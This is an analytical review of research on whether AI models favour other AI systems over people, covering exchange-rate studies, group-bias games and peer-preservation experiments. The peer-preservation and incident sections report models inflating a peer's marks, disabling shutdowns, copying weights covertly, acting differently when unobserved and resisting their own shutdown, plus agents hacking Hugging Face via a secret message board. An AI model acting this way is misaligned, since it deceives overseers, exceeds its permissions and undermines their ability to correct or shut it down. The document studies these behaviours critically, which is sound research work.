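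General enthusiasm for technology cannot easily explain this, since both groups were computing programs. But the excess fell to about 15% (*p* = 0.045) among programs with a record from the previous year, so the models may have exaggerated most when they had the least information.

### Enthusiasm or loyalty

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest three explanations for these results, but their experiments did not test any of them. The simplest is that models repeat the enthusiasm of their training text, which often links AI with growth and high pay. The second is that training on human ratings may reward ambitious advice. The third is that a model may favour AI because developers tell it that it is an AI assistant, and only this explanation involves the model's identity.

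Loyalty is a poor explanation because most of the immediate benefit would go to people. For example, an inflated salary estimate could help a machine-learning engineer get higher pay from a company that builds AI.

Researchers could repeat the title swap with jobs in other fashionable fields, such as "blockchain engineer" or "quantum computing researcher". If models inflated those salaries too, in proportion to how favourably the training text describes each field, enthusiasm absorbed from that text would be enough to explain the bias. Researchers could also test a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an AI assistant. It should already have absorbed that enthusiasm. If the bias appeared only after the model learned to describe itself as an AI, and no such change occurred for other fashionable fields, loyalty would become a more plausible explanation.

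### How researchers put a price on lives

The best-known evidence that models value AI systems above people comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting Earth. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

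They then looked for utilities, numbers that measure how much the model values each outcome, that would best reproduce these choices. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*). The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the average utilities differ by 0.5 and the square root equals 1, the model chooses *x* about 69% of the time. Such utilities fitted the choices of larger models better, and the largest models almost never preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

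To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people or years of life at stake. They described the utility of *N* units of something, *X*, as

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *a* measures how strongly the model responds to larger numbers and *b* is the utility of a single unit. The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of numbers that makes their utilities equal. If both groups have the same *a*, one life from the first group is worth exp((*b*₁ − *b*₂) / *a*) lives from the second.

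This formula can turn a mild preference into an alarming exchange rate. Suppose *b*₁ − *b*₂ is 0.5, so that with the variances above the model chooses one life from the first group over one from the second 69% of the time. If *a* is 0.5, the exchange rate is 2.7 to 1. If *a* is 0.25, it is 7.4 to 1, although the 69% figure is unchanged. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives will therefore produce extreme exchange rates.

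By this method, GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues also compared the wellbeing of particular people and AI systems, measured in quality-adjusted life years, which count both the length and quality of life. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people.

### Whether the exchange rates are real preferences

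A forced choice can make a model appear to have a preference when it has none. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models sometimes picked the same letter in whichever order the options appeared, and argued that this is how models express indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split. This correction is sensible, but any small lean toward one option that remains can still produce a large exchange rate.

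*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested what happens when a model can decline to choose. GPT-4o compared lives from different countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose "No preference" for every pair. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it again valued lives from some countries above others. The experiment did not include AI systems, but the lack of a neutral option could also affect comparisons between AI and people.

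The neutral answers do not prove that GPT-4o has no preference, since a model may have learned that declining is the acceptable reply. An agent with one dose of medicine and two patients has to choose, so a preference that appears only in forced choices could still matter. But such a preference is weak evidence that the model would sacrifice several people for one.

Another difficulty is that the question is about which state of the world is better, not whom the model would save. If an AI gained a year of wellbeing, that would also show that AI systems can have wellbeing, which would be important news in itself. A model could choose that world for this reason, even if it would not choose to benefit an AI at a person's expense.

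Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar when they translated the questions into other languages, rephrased them or placed them inside long software logs. However, none of these changes gave the model another task in which the choice was relevant.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 outcomes to compare, either as a plain question or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason before choosing. The overall ranking barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But for the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. This figure compares utilities, not numbers of lives, so it does not translate directly into an error margin for GPT-4o's exchange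 rates.

Some comparisons between AI and human life reversed depending on the writing context. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts. Even the school-essay result is doubtful evidence of favouring AI, because someone who fears AI getting out of control might also want to stop it from modifying itself.

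Researchers also disagree about whether models have coherent preferences at all. Hung (2026) reports in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* that *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) gave models trade-offs written for AI systems and found coherent preferences in only 10.4% of the model-category combinations it tested.

Hung examined how far such disagreements could come from the way researchers ask. Eight models considered 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI, such as shutdown or losing its memory between conversations, in five question formats. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. Among the other five, 87.6% of the variation in preferences between models depended on the format. A claim that one model values its survival more than another does is therefore unreliable if it comes from a single format. The result weakens claims about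 preferences that all models share less, because it concerns only the differences between models.

### Saving a human or an android

*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model would put AI before people more directly than exchange rates do. It cast 12 models, most of them from 2025 or earlier, as androids (humanlike robots) and gave each model three dilemmas 118 times. The table shows the share of answers that put human interests first.

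| What the model could do | All 12 models | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice an android to save a human | 94–100% | 100% | 94% |
| Sacrifice an android to save information that could save a human | 61–100% | 100% | 61% |
| Kill an android to obtain information needed for human safety | 0–100% | 23% | 1% |

When a human life was directly at stake, the models nearly always sacrificed the android. GPT-4o did so every time, although it valued some AI systems above some people when measured by Mazeika and colleagues' method. The two results don't strictly contradict, because the android dilemma did not specify the same people or amounts of wellbeing. But they make it hard to believe that GPT-4o has a general rule of putting AI first.

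Seven of the 12 models usually refused to kill an android for information. Li and colleagues see this as inconsistent with the models' willingness to sacrifice androids in the other dilemmas. One reason Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave was that the killing would reinforce the idea that androids are tools without value, which suggests some concern for androids.

A simpler explanation is that the models refuse because the shooting would kill someone as a means to an end. Many people would divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save several others, yet would refuse to shoot someone for information that might save the same number. To test this, researchers could make the victim human and those in danger androids. If the models still refused to shoot, their refusal would have little to do with favouring androids.

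The models may also have recognised the killing dilemma, which Li and colleagues based on a scene in the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. In the scene, an android's creator offers it information if it shoots another android. This tests whether the android puts its mission before empathy, and a model trained on text about the game may refuse because refusing is the sympathetic choice. When the researchers compared a text-only dilemma with a matching scene from the game, including images and dialogue, the choices of nine of the 12 models differed significantly between the two.

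### When concern for AI is partial

A model can give some weight to the welfare of AI systems without being biased towards them. An impartial agent gives equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them, and no extra weight to its own group. Someone who believes that octopuses feel pain, and wants fishermen to treat them better, isn't being loyal to octopuses. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) notes that some authors consider it unethical to assume from the start that AI systems have no welfare. An impartial agent that accepted this view would give AI systems some weight.

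The weight an agent gives to harm to AI systems depends on the probability it assigns to their being able to suffer. Suppose it puts that probability at *p*, and believes that if AI systems can suffer, their suffering matters as much as a person's. It would count harm to one AI as *p* times the same harm to a person. If *p* is 0.1, it would save one person rather than nine AI systems, but eleven AI systems rather than one person. Because *p* cannot be more than 1, it would never prefer saving one AI to saving one person from the same harm.

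By this reasoning, an exchange rate that values one AI more than one person needs further explanation, and partiality is only one possibility. The agent might believe that AI systems feel more intensely than people. It might also think that a middle-class American already has a good life and that an extra year of wellbeing should go to someone worse off. The following changes to the dilemma would help separate partiality from these beliefs.

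| Change to the dilemma | An impartial agent | An agent partial to AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot suffer and is of no use to anyone | Gives the AI no weight | Still accepts some human loss to save it |
| An alien replaces the AI, with the same capacity to suffer and the same prospects | Chooses as before | Does less for the alien than for the AI |
| The harm to the human grows step by step | Saves the human once that harm outweighs the expected harm to the AI | Keeps saving the AI beyond that point |

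The comparison with an alien is the most useful because researchers do not need to know whether AI systems can suffer. The agent may hold any view on that question, as long as the dilemma gives the alien and the AI the same capacities. If the agent consistently did more for the AI, its reason would have to be something about AI as such. To pass the breadth test, it would also have to do more for AI systems from rival companies.

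None of these studies compared an AI with an equally sentient non-AI being, so they cannot show that any model is partial to AI. The model also gives up nothing when it answers a hypothetical dilemma, unlike in tasks where an agent can protect another model only by disobeying its own instructions.

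## How agents divide rewards between their own group and humans

The best direct evidence that models pick up group bias from human writing comes from *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had 77 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, each write about 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and about 1,000 beginning "They are". A separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

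For 56 of the models, the researchers could give just "We are" or "They are" and let the model continue. Across these models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". For example, if 30% of a model's "They are" sentences were positive, about 45% of its "We are" sentences would be. In human sentences from four collections of web text that developers use for training, the figures were 68% and 70%. Most of the 56 models did not differ significantly from the human average.

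To test whether the bias came from human writing, Hu and colleagues trained three families of older models further on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats. Before this training, "We are" sentences had 86% higher odds of being positive than "They are" sentences, and "They are" sentences had 83% higher odds of being negative. Afterwards, the figures were 361% and 550%. They then repeated the training on a small GPT-2 model after removing positive sentences about "us" and negative sentences about "them" from the tweets. The bias stayed near its original level or fell below it. The researchers could not afford to train a large model from scratch on cleaned text, but the experiment shows that such sentences in the training text can cause the bias.

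Later training seems to weaken both warmth towards "us" and hostility towards "them". Models trained on human preferences showed less of each bias than the base models they came from. Part of this difference may come from the prompt, because chat models needed a longer one that included a random sentence from the web. In real conversations, chatbots still wrote more warmly about "us" than about "them", although their users were more hostile to "them" than the chatbots were. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026) reports similar biases in Chinese, where instruction training often narrowed the gap in sentiment but had less effect on the gap in toxic language.

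The in-groups in these sentences were groups of people, not AI. One GPT-2 model continued "We are" with "a group of talented young people", and the models trained on tweets wrote as Republicans or Democrats. The models had learned how people write about "us", but the text they were continuing determined who "us" was.

### Thirteen ways to divide the points

Wang and colleagues randomly sorted 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, into two groups and gave them a version of Tajfel's task. In each trial, an agent picked one of 13 columns from a payoff table, and each column set how many points two recipients would get. The agent got nothing from its own choice and knew only which groups the recipients belonged to.

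In one payoff table, every point that one recipient gained cost the other a point. These are five of its columns:

| | Column 1 | Column 4 | Column 7 | Column 10 | Column 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recipient | 18 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Second recipient | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 17 |

When the recipients came from different groups, the first was always a member of the agent's own group, so a low column number means favouritism towards that group. The average choice was 4.17, which gives nearly 15 points to the agent's fellow member and 9 to the other recipient. When both recipients came from the same group, the averages were 6.84 and 6.88, close to an even split.

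Wang and colleagues then put all 64 agents in one group and told them that everyone in the other group was human. The average choice rose to 6.72, which did not differ significantly from the choices within a group. The same happened with two other payoff tables, one in which favouritism reduced the outsider's payoff by more and one in which it reduced it by less.

| What the outsider loses, roughly, for each point the in-group member gains | Average column, other group made up of agents | Average column, other group described as human |
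|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 point | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 |

The strongest bias, in the last row, is weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks. In that table, the even split takes 2 points from each recipient, while column 1 gives 19 to one and takes 14 from the other, which gives a higher total. An agent that cared mainly about the total would need only a slight preference for its own side to choose column 1. The first row is better evidence. There the even split gives both recipients nothing, and the average choice lay between a column giving 6 and −9 and one giving 4 and −5, so agents accepted a lower total to put their own side ahead.

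Wang and colleagues describe this as both in-group favouritism and out-group derogation, but the tables cannot distinguish between the two. Any gain for one recipient was an equal loss for the other, so an agent that wanted only to help its own group also had to reduce the outsider's points. A table in which the agent could reduce the outsider's points without helping anyone would test for derogation.

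### When the agent does not know who is human

Wang and colleagues explain the results by saying that models learn group bias from human writing and show it by default, but also learn a norm of treating people fairly. In their account, this norm suppresses the bias only while the agent believes it is dealing with people. When the researchers led agents to believe that the other group was not really human, the bias against that group returned.

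The agents were now giving less to recipients described as human, but an agent misled in this way thinks it is slighting other agents. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in how agents identify people, not hostility towards them, although the mistake still harms people. Consistent with this reading, the choices returned to roughly even splits when the researchers kept unverified claims about identity out of the agents' records.

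The weakness could still matter in practice, because an agent that negotiates by email often cannot check whether the other party is a person. As more of its correspondents turn out to be software, it may start to assume that all of them are.

Models also treated humans as an exception in an experiment by Soffer and colleagues, where the label "human" did not significantly change how often they adopted a majority's wrong answer. But the rate fell from 13.3% to 4.2% when the researchers used arbitrary labels, putting the model in Group Blue and the majority in Group Green. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to defer to people may keep models from giving human opinions less weight, as they usually do with an out-group's. They also note that models may assume unlabelled participants are human, in which case the label "human" would add no information.

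The evidence for a protective norm is weaker in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, which used one model in one simulation. The prompts cast each agent as a boarding-school pupil with a name and hobbies. One agent explained that it had given 19 points to "my classmate in Group A" to support its own group. So even the bias between groups of agents was loyalty to a school team, and the agent may not have seen "humans" as a rival team. The agents also read that their own final result depended on how others shared points, so some may have favoured their group in the hope that it would favour them.

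A better design would put both AI systems and people in each of the two arbitrary groups. If an agent in Group A gave more to an AI from Group B than to a person from Group A, it would be putting AI ahead of its assigned group. If it gave more to the person, it would be following the group label, as the boys in Tajfel's experiments did.

### Favouritism that agents copy

The agents in this simulation could not keep points for themselves. When Chen let agents do so, the advantage a fellow member got from the group label alone fell from 6.2 points out of 10 to 1.8 on GPT-4.1 mini. Chen had eight agents at a time play ten rounds in two arbitrarily named groups, using 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models.

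Agents' choices depended more on what they had seen their group do than on the label. Chen showed the agents invented histories of the ten rounds. GPT-5.6 Terra gave fellow members 9.0 points more than outsiders when the history showed each group favouring itself, and 9.0 points less when it showed Terra's own group favouring the other. An even-handed history brought the difference close to zero. All 15 OpenAI models reversed their preference in this way, though the smallest did so only weakly.

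This is some evidence that models aren't merely repeating what they have read about Tajfel's experiments, since a model repeating his result would not favour the other group. It also makes a fixed loyalty to their own group unlikely. Most of the stronger models gave more weight to an individual's record than to group membership, so they gave more to a generous outsider than to a stingy member of their own group.

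The newest models showed almost no bias from the label alone. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave fellow members less than half a point extra, whether or not they could keep points. But after a history of favouritism, Astra and Sonnet favoured their own group by 5.6 and 5.7 points. Astra had stayed fair in live play because every agent began by splitting evenly and then copied what it saw. Opus, by contrast, copied generosity towards the other group but mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own.

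None of Chen's agents had a human partner. If agents copy how they have seen other agents treat people, a few that short-change customers could lead the rest to do the same, even if none of them favours AI. Repeating Wang and colleagues' experiment with false histories could test this.

Copied favouritism would be hard to spot if it took the form of extra kindness. In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) had 20 agents at a time interact over 500 turns, choosing actions such as complimenting, cooperating with or criticising another agent. With six small open models, agents came to trust their own group more when they could see group labels, and showed no bias when they could not. Visible labels changed who received which actions without making negative actions more common overall, so a company that only counted hostile acts in its logs would miss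 the bias.

Lee also limited how often agents could cooperate, since psychologists expect competition for scarce resources to worsen group conflict. But the gap in trust shrank in all six models. The limit may have caused this directly by leaving agents fewer chances to do favours for anyone.

### Sharing with a person or an AI

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, changing only whether the partner is a person or an AI. It uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The models played both roles, with stakes of different sizes.

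*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* reports that models acting as proposers offered a large share of the total, and an even larger share when the responder was human. Some offered more than half. An agent that favoured AI would have made its better offers to other AI systems. Larger offers also reduced the model's own payoff, though only in game points.

The larger offers to people might still reflect caution rather than generosity. People often reject low offers in this game, so a proposer who knows this has reason to offer them more than it would offer a machine that accepts anything. Caution explains the very high offers less well, because few people would reject an even split. Running the dictator game with both human and machine recipients would separate the two motives more clearly, because recipients in that game cannot refuse.

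A model's generosity to people also depends on how its training data describes them. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles about the same everyday uses of AI. The articles for one copy described people mostly using chatbots to help others, while those for another described people using them to exploit others. The models then played a trust game, in which a player starts with $10 and sends some of it to a partner. The amount sent triples, and the partner may return part of it.

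The model that had read about helpful users sent about $8.60 to a partner with a record of ten fair exchanges, whether the prompt described the partner as a person or as a user of AI assistants. The model that had read about exploitative users sent such a partner $7.30 if described as a person and only $3.70 if described as a user of AI assistants. When a random device with the same good record decided how much to return, both models sent about $9. The articles had therefore made the second model less trusting of people, especially users of AI assistants, but had not made it send less in general.

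When partners had no record, the two kinds of article changed what models sent to people more than what they sent to AI agents. A model could therefore come to treat AI agents better than people because its training text described people negatively, even if it had learned nothing good about AI. The membership test would detect this difference, but it would be a mistake to call it loyalty to AI. Developers could reduce it by correcting what models read about their users.

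Models may also cooperate more readily with AI systems because they expect those systems to make the same decisions they do. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Eight of the nine almost always defected when they knew nothing about their partner. The researchers then told the models how similar the partner's decisions were to their own, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the change complete by 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all above that.

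The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a player who cooperates alone gets 0 and one who defects alone gets 4. A model treats the score *b* as the probability that the partner will make the same choice, and assumes that the partner otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 3*b* on average. Defecting is worth 2, because the partner defects either way. The model does better by cooperating when

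3*b* > 2,

or when *b* is above about 67%. Whether a partner's similarity is a good reason to cooperate is an old dispute in decision theory, since one player's choice does not cause the other's. But the calculation gives no weight to the partner's welfare, and the models' reasoning rarely mentioned the welfare of both players.

If models expect other AI systems to decide as they do and people to decide differently, this reasoning would lead them to cooperate more with AI. This is a prediction, because Kundu and colleagues used only AI partners. A study could test it by giving a model a human partner with a score of 90% and an AI partner with a score of 30%. A model that follows the calculation would cooperate with the person.

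## Protecting other AI systems from shutdown

In the sharing games, an agent that favoured another AI lost a few points at most. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) gave eight models a more serious choice, in which they could protect another AI only by going against their instructions. All eight did so at least some of the time, a behaviour the paper calls peer-preservation. Five of the models were American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) and three were Chinese (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7).

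### A failing colleague

The scenarios took place at a fictional AI company called OpenBrain. The model either assessed the work of another AI agent (its peer) or managed files on a server that held the peer's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Doing the job properly would lead to the peer's shutdown. In one scenario, the model marked 20 of the peer's answers, which the researchers had chosen to be bad enough that an honest mark would fall below the threshold for keeping the peer in service.

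The instructions did not ask the model to protect anyone. The model learned from a company file or a stored memory how well it and the peer had worked together. This record included a trust score out of 10, which was 9.5 for a cooperative peer, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one.

The misconduct took four forms. Models inflated the peer's marks, disabled the shutdown, or copied the peer's weights to another server to save them from deletion. Some also followed the rules when they believed people were monitoring them and protected the peer when they believed nobody was.

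*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) gives some of the rates from an earlier version of the study, which covered seven of the models. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a cooperative peer in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97% of trials. It was the most extreme model overall and engaged in all four kinds of misconduct.

These are the highest rates in the study, so they are weak evidence of how often a typical model would protect a peer. They may also be unstable. When other researchers repeated the experiments on five of the models later in 2026, their rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some of those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they ran Gemini 3 Flash again with the same set-up, possibly because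 Google had changed the model in the meantime.

Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly protected its peers openly. It refused to carry out tasks that would shut them down, called the shutdown "unethical", and argued that the peer deserved an appeal first. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that she did not know why Haiku was open when the other models tended to act covertly. Kahn points out that Anthropic promises in its written guidance for Claude to try to preserve the weights of retired models, which might have suggested to Claude that deleting a model is a serious matter. An open refusal is much less dangerous than a secret one, because the person in charge finds out and can shut the peer down another way.

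The researchers also ran the weight-copying scenarios in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, programs that companies use to run real agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied the weights frequently, so the behaviour does not depend on special testing software, although the company and the peer were still invented.

### Good partners and bad ones

Models protected cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones, but all seven models in the earlier version protected even uncooperative peers to some degree. The stronger protection of cooperative peers looks like attachment to a particular partner. It resembles Chen's finding in the sharing games, where most of the stronger models gave more weight to an individual's record than to its group.

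Protecting an uncooperative peer is better evidence of group loyalty than protecting a cooperative one, because the model is helping an AI that has done nothing to earn it. But a model that objected to shutting down any agent, or to firing any employee, would also protect an uncooperative peer.

The presence of a peer also affected how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials with a peer and 1% without one. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it were gone, its peer would "lose its partner". This could be concern for the peer, or the model could be continuing text that had started to read like a story about two companions.

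### Why a model might protect a peer

In their research centre's newsletter, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), Potter and colleagues describe "peer-preservation" as a label for observed behaviour and do not claim that models are conscious or have genuine intentions. The label still suggests a motive to most readers. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) similarly objects to the word "rogue" in coverage of other agent incidents, calling it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues.

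*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the researchers' own suggestions, which include "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" and "something resembling AI solidarity". Of these, only solidarity would be loyalty to AI as a group. An aversion to harm could come from safety training, in which developers teach models not to hurt people. A model may extend this lesson to anything that behaves like a colleague. Haiku's call for an appeal fits this explanation well, since people usually demand appeals for employees facing dismissal.

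The models may also have been playing a role. The record of how well the two agents got on is irrelevant to whether the peer's answers are correct, so a model trained on a lot of fiction may treat it as a hint about what should happen next. The name OpenBrain may be another hint, because the AI company in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI systems turn against their developers, has the same name.

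Earlier research on self-preservation gives some reason to take the role-play explanation seriously. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind reported in March 2026 that models had schemed to avoid shutdown largely because the prompts stressed the importance of achieving a goal. The scheming almost disappeared without such language. Song answers that the prompts in the peer experiments contained no such language. That addresses the DeepMind finding, but a scenario can still suggest a story for the model to act out, even if the prompt doesn't stress a goal.

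Models may also have suspected they were being tested. This could have distorted the results in either direction, since a suspicious model might behave unusually well or do what it thinks the experimenters want. In the replication, smaller models in the Qwen3.5 family protected peers more than larger ones did, though not at every step in size. One of the replicators' guesses is that smaller models are worse at noticing tests. If so, the larger models' better behaviour might not carry over to real work.

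In the scenarios with files, a model that copies a peer's weights may simply be following ordinary system administration practice. Careful administrators often make a backup before wiping a server, especially of something expensive that nobody can easily recreate. Researchers could test this explanation by replacing the weights with another irreplaceable file, such as the only copy of a medical dataset. If models saved the dataset just as often, concern for the peer would be a poor explanation of the copying.

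The models' written reasoning shows that they didn't misbehave simply by mistake. Gemini 3 Flash weighed giving accurate marks against protecting its partner. In the replication, Kimi K2.5 acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and justified going ahead in 99% of the runs in which it misbehaved. But a model could knowingly break an instruction out of solidarity, out of a dislike of causing harm, or because the character it is playing would do so.

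### A human employee in place of the AI

The replicators confirmed that models generally protect cooperative peers more. They then replaced the AI peer with a human employee whom the company would fire for a low score, keeping the record of past cooperation the same. This tests whether group membership affects how much a model protects a peer when it has to break its instructions to help.

If models protect peers out of solidarity with AI, they should protect a human less than another AI, but if they dislike harming anyone they work with, they should protect both. Role-play would probably also lead them to protect both, because stories about people who cover for a colleague are at least as common as stories about loyal robots.

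Across the four models in this experiment, protection of AI peers and of human employees did not differ significantly. The models had registered the change from AI peer to human employee, since a separate model that read their reports identified the employee as a person in at least 99.8% of runs.

The human version of the experiment is the best available evidence against solidarity as the main cause. It suggests that much of the behaviour is leniency towards whoever is about to be removed, whether a person or an AI system. Without that comparison, the rates of up to 99% could be mistaken for models siding with each other against people. The leniency is still a problem for a company that uses a model to assess its staff or software, because the model may hide poor work by either.

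The experiment could have missed a moderate difference, though. The replicators ran each combination of model, scenario and relationship 50 times. Suppose a model protects AI peers in 60% of runs and human employees in 45%. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 50 is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 50 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 50) ≈ 0.099,

or about 10 percentage points. A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, so an experiment of this size would miss this 15-point gap about two times in three. For a good chance (80%) of detecting a gap when rates are near 50%, the gap would have to be about 28 points. An effect as small as the one Soffer and colleagues found for the label "AI assistant" would be invisible here.

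Combining all four models and all three relationships would give 600 runs on each side in each scenario and reduce the margin of error to about 6 points. That would rule out a large preference shared by all the models, but a preference for AI in one model could cancel out a preference for humans in another.

The two versions also differ in the amount of harm involved. A person who loses a job can find another, but an AI whose weights are gone has no future. A model that sees deletion as something like death would have reason to do more for the AI even if it were impartial, so equal protection might mean that it values the human more. A model that thinks AI systems cannot suffer would have reason to do less for the AI, so equal protection might reflect some bias towards the AI. Researchers could make the harms more similar by having the company move the AI or the employee to a less important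 job.

The human version also covers only part of the original behaviour. It tests whether models grade an employee too leniently, but it has no equivalent of Gemini 3 Pro's weight-copying, because a person has no weights to copy.

A model that protects an AI and a person equally when each appears alone might still choose the AI if it could save only one. Potter and colleagues have also examined a forced choice of this kind, between an AI peer and a human partner. Such a choice is closer to situations where favouritism would hurt people, because helping one means abandoning the other. In *ABHBench*, models given a hypothetical choice of this kind nearly always saved the human.

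### Help and sabotage among agents

If models are loyal to AI as a group, that loyalty should also extend to systems from other developers. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) observed five models in seven settings for signs that they consider one another's welfare for its own sake. In one setting, another agent expressed distress, and in another, the model designed an experiment on other models. Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to show the most concern. It was the most likely to support a distressed agent and to give the models in its experiments a way to leave.

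Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more concern for models from their own family than for others, which is a narrower preference than loyalty to AI in general. Opus 4.8 also helped more when it had to sacrifice less. People normally do this too, but it suggests that the concern a model shows when little sacrifice is required is a poor guide to how much it would sacrifice. Cassel and colleagues stress that they measured only apparent concern, since a model can help another for reasons unrelated to the other model's welfare.

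Other agents from a single developer have worked against each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three agents had to convert the same program, each into a different programming language. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they sabotaged the others' work while protecting their own. Unlike the models in the experiments by Potter and colleagues, which put a peer first, these agents put their task first. Any solidarity among them was too weak to prevent this, even though the conflict came from badly coordinated orders.

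### The Hugging Face incident

Agents have also worked together without permission outside invented scenarios. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff from the evaluator METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

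The incident shows that agents can organise themselves against their developer's wishes, but it is weak evidence of loyalty. All the agents were OpenAI's, and agents with similar tasks can gain from sharing what they find. Cassel and colleagues consider it unclear whether the agents acted even partly out of concern for one another's welfare.

i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that METR has documented cases in which agents sacrificed their own chance of completing a task to benefit the group. This comes closer to passing the cost test, since the agent loses something it was trained to pursue. But the sacrifice may be teamwork rather than loyalty, as when a footballer passes instead of shooting because the team is more likely to win. To separate the two, researchers would have to test whether agents still made the sacrifice when the group gained nothing from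 it except the survival of another AI.

*OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to train its models to distrust instructions from other agents that arrive outside approved channels. That should make another secret message board less useful, whatever the agents' motives. It would probably do little about peer-preservation, because the peers in the peer-preservation experiments did not ask for help. The models acted to protect them after reading a record of their past work together.

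## What favouritism would mean if AI systems held power

A company that catches an agent protecting another AI can retrain the agent or switch it off. If AI systems ran the company, as well as banks and government ministries, perhaps nobody could do that, and a bias that is now a nuisance might shape how people live. The argument that it would do so has four steps.

1. AI systems favour other AI systems as a group.
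2. This favouritism is a motive that guides their actions, and not just a habit in how they read text.
3. The motive survives further training and greater ability.
4. A system in control would act on the motive at people's expense.

If all four steps are true, people under AI control would live as a subordinate out-group. Because every step has to be right, the conclusion is much less certain than any single step. Someone who considers each step 80% likely, given the ones before it, should consider the conclusion about 41% likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). At 50% per step, the figure is about 6%.

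### Do AI systems favour one another as a group?

Group loyalty would explain several findings at once. Hu and colleagues found a bias towards "us" in nearly all the base models they tested, so models learn to favour an in-group before developers train them as assistants. Models also prefer product descriptions written by competitors' models to ones written by people, and they disobey instructions in order to keep another AI running. Without loyalty, each finding needs its own explanation, such as a preference for a certain style or a reluctance to harm a colleague.

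But some experimental results don't fit loyalty to AI, which should have led models to favour AI in each case. Models liked a text less once they learned that an AI wrote it, offered more to people than to AI partners, and protected AI peers and human employees about equally.

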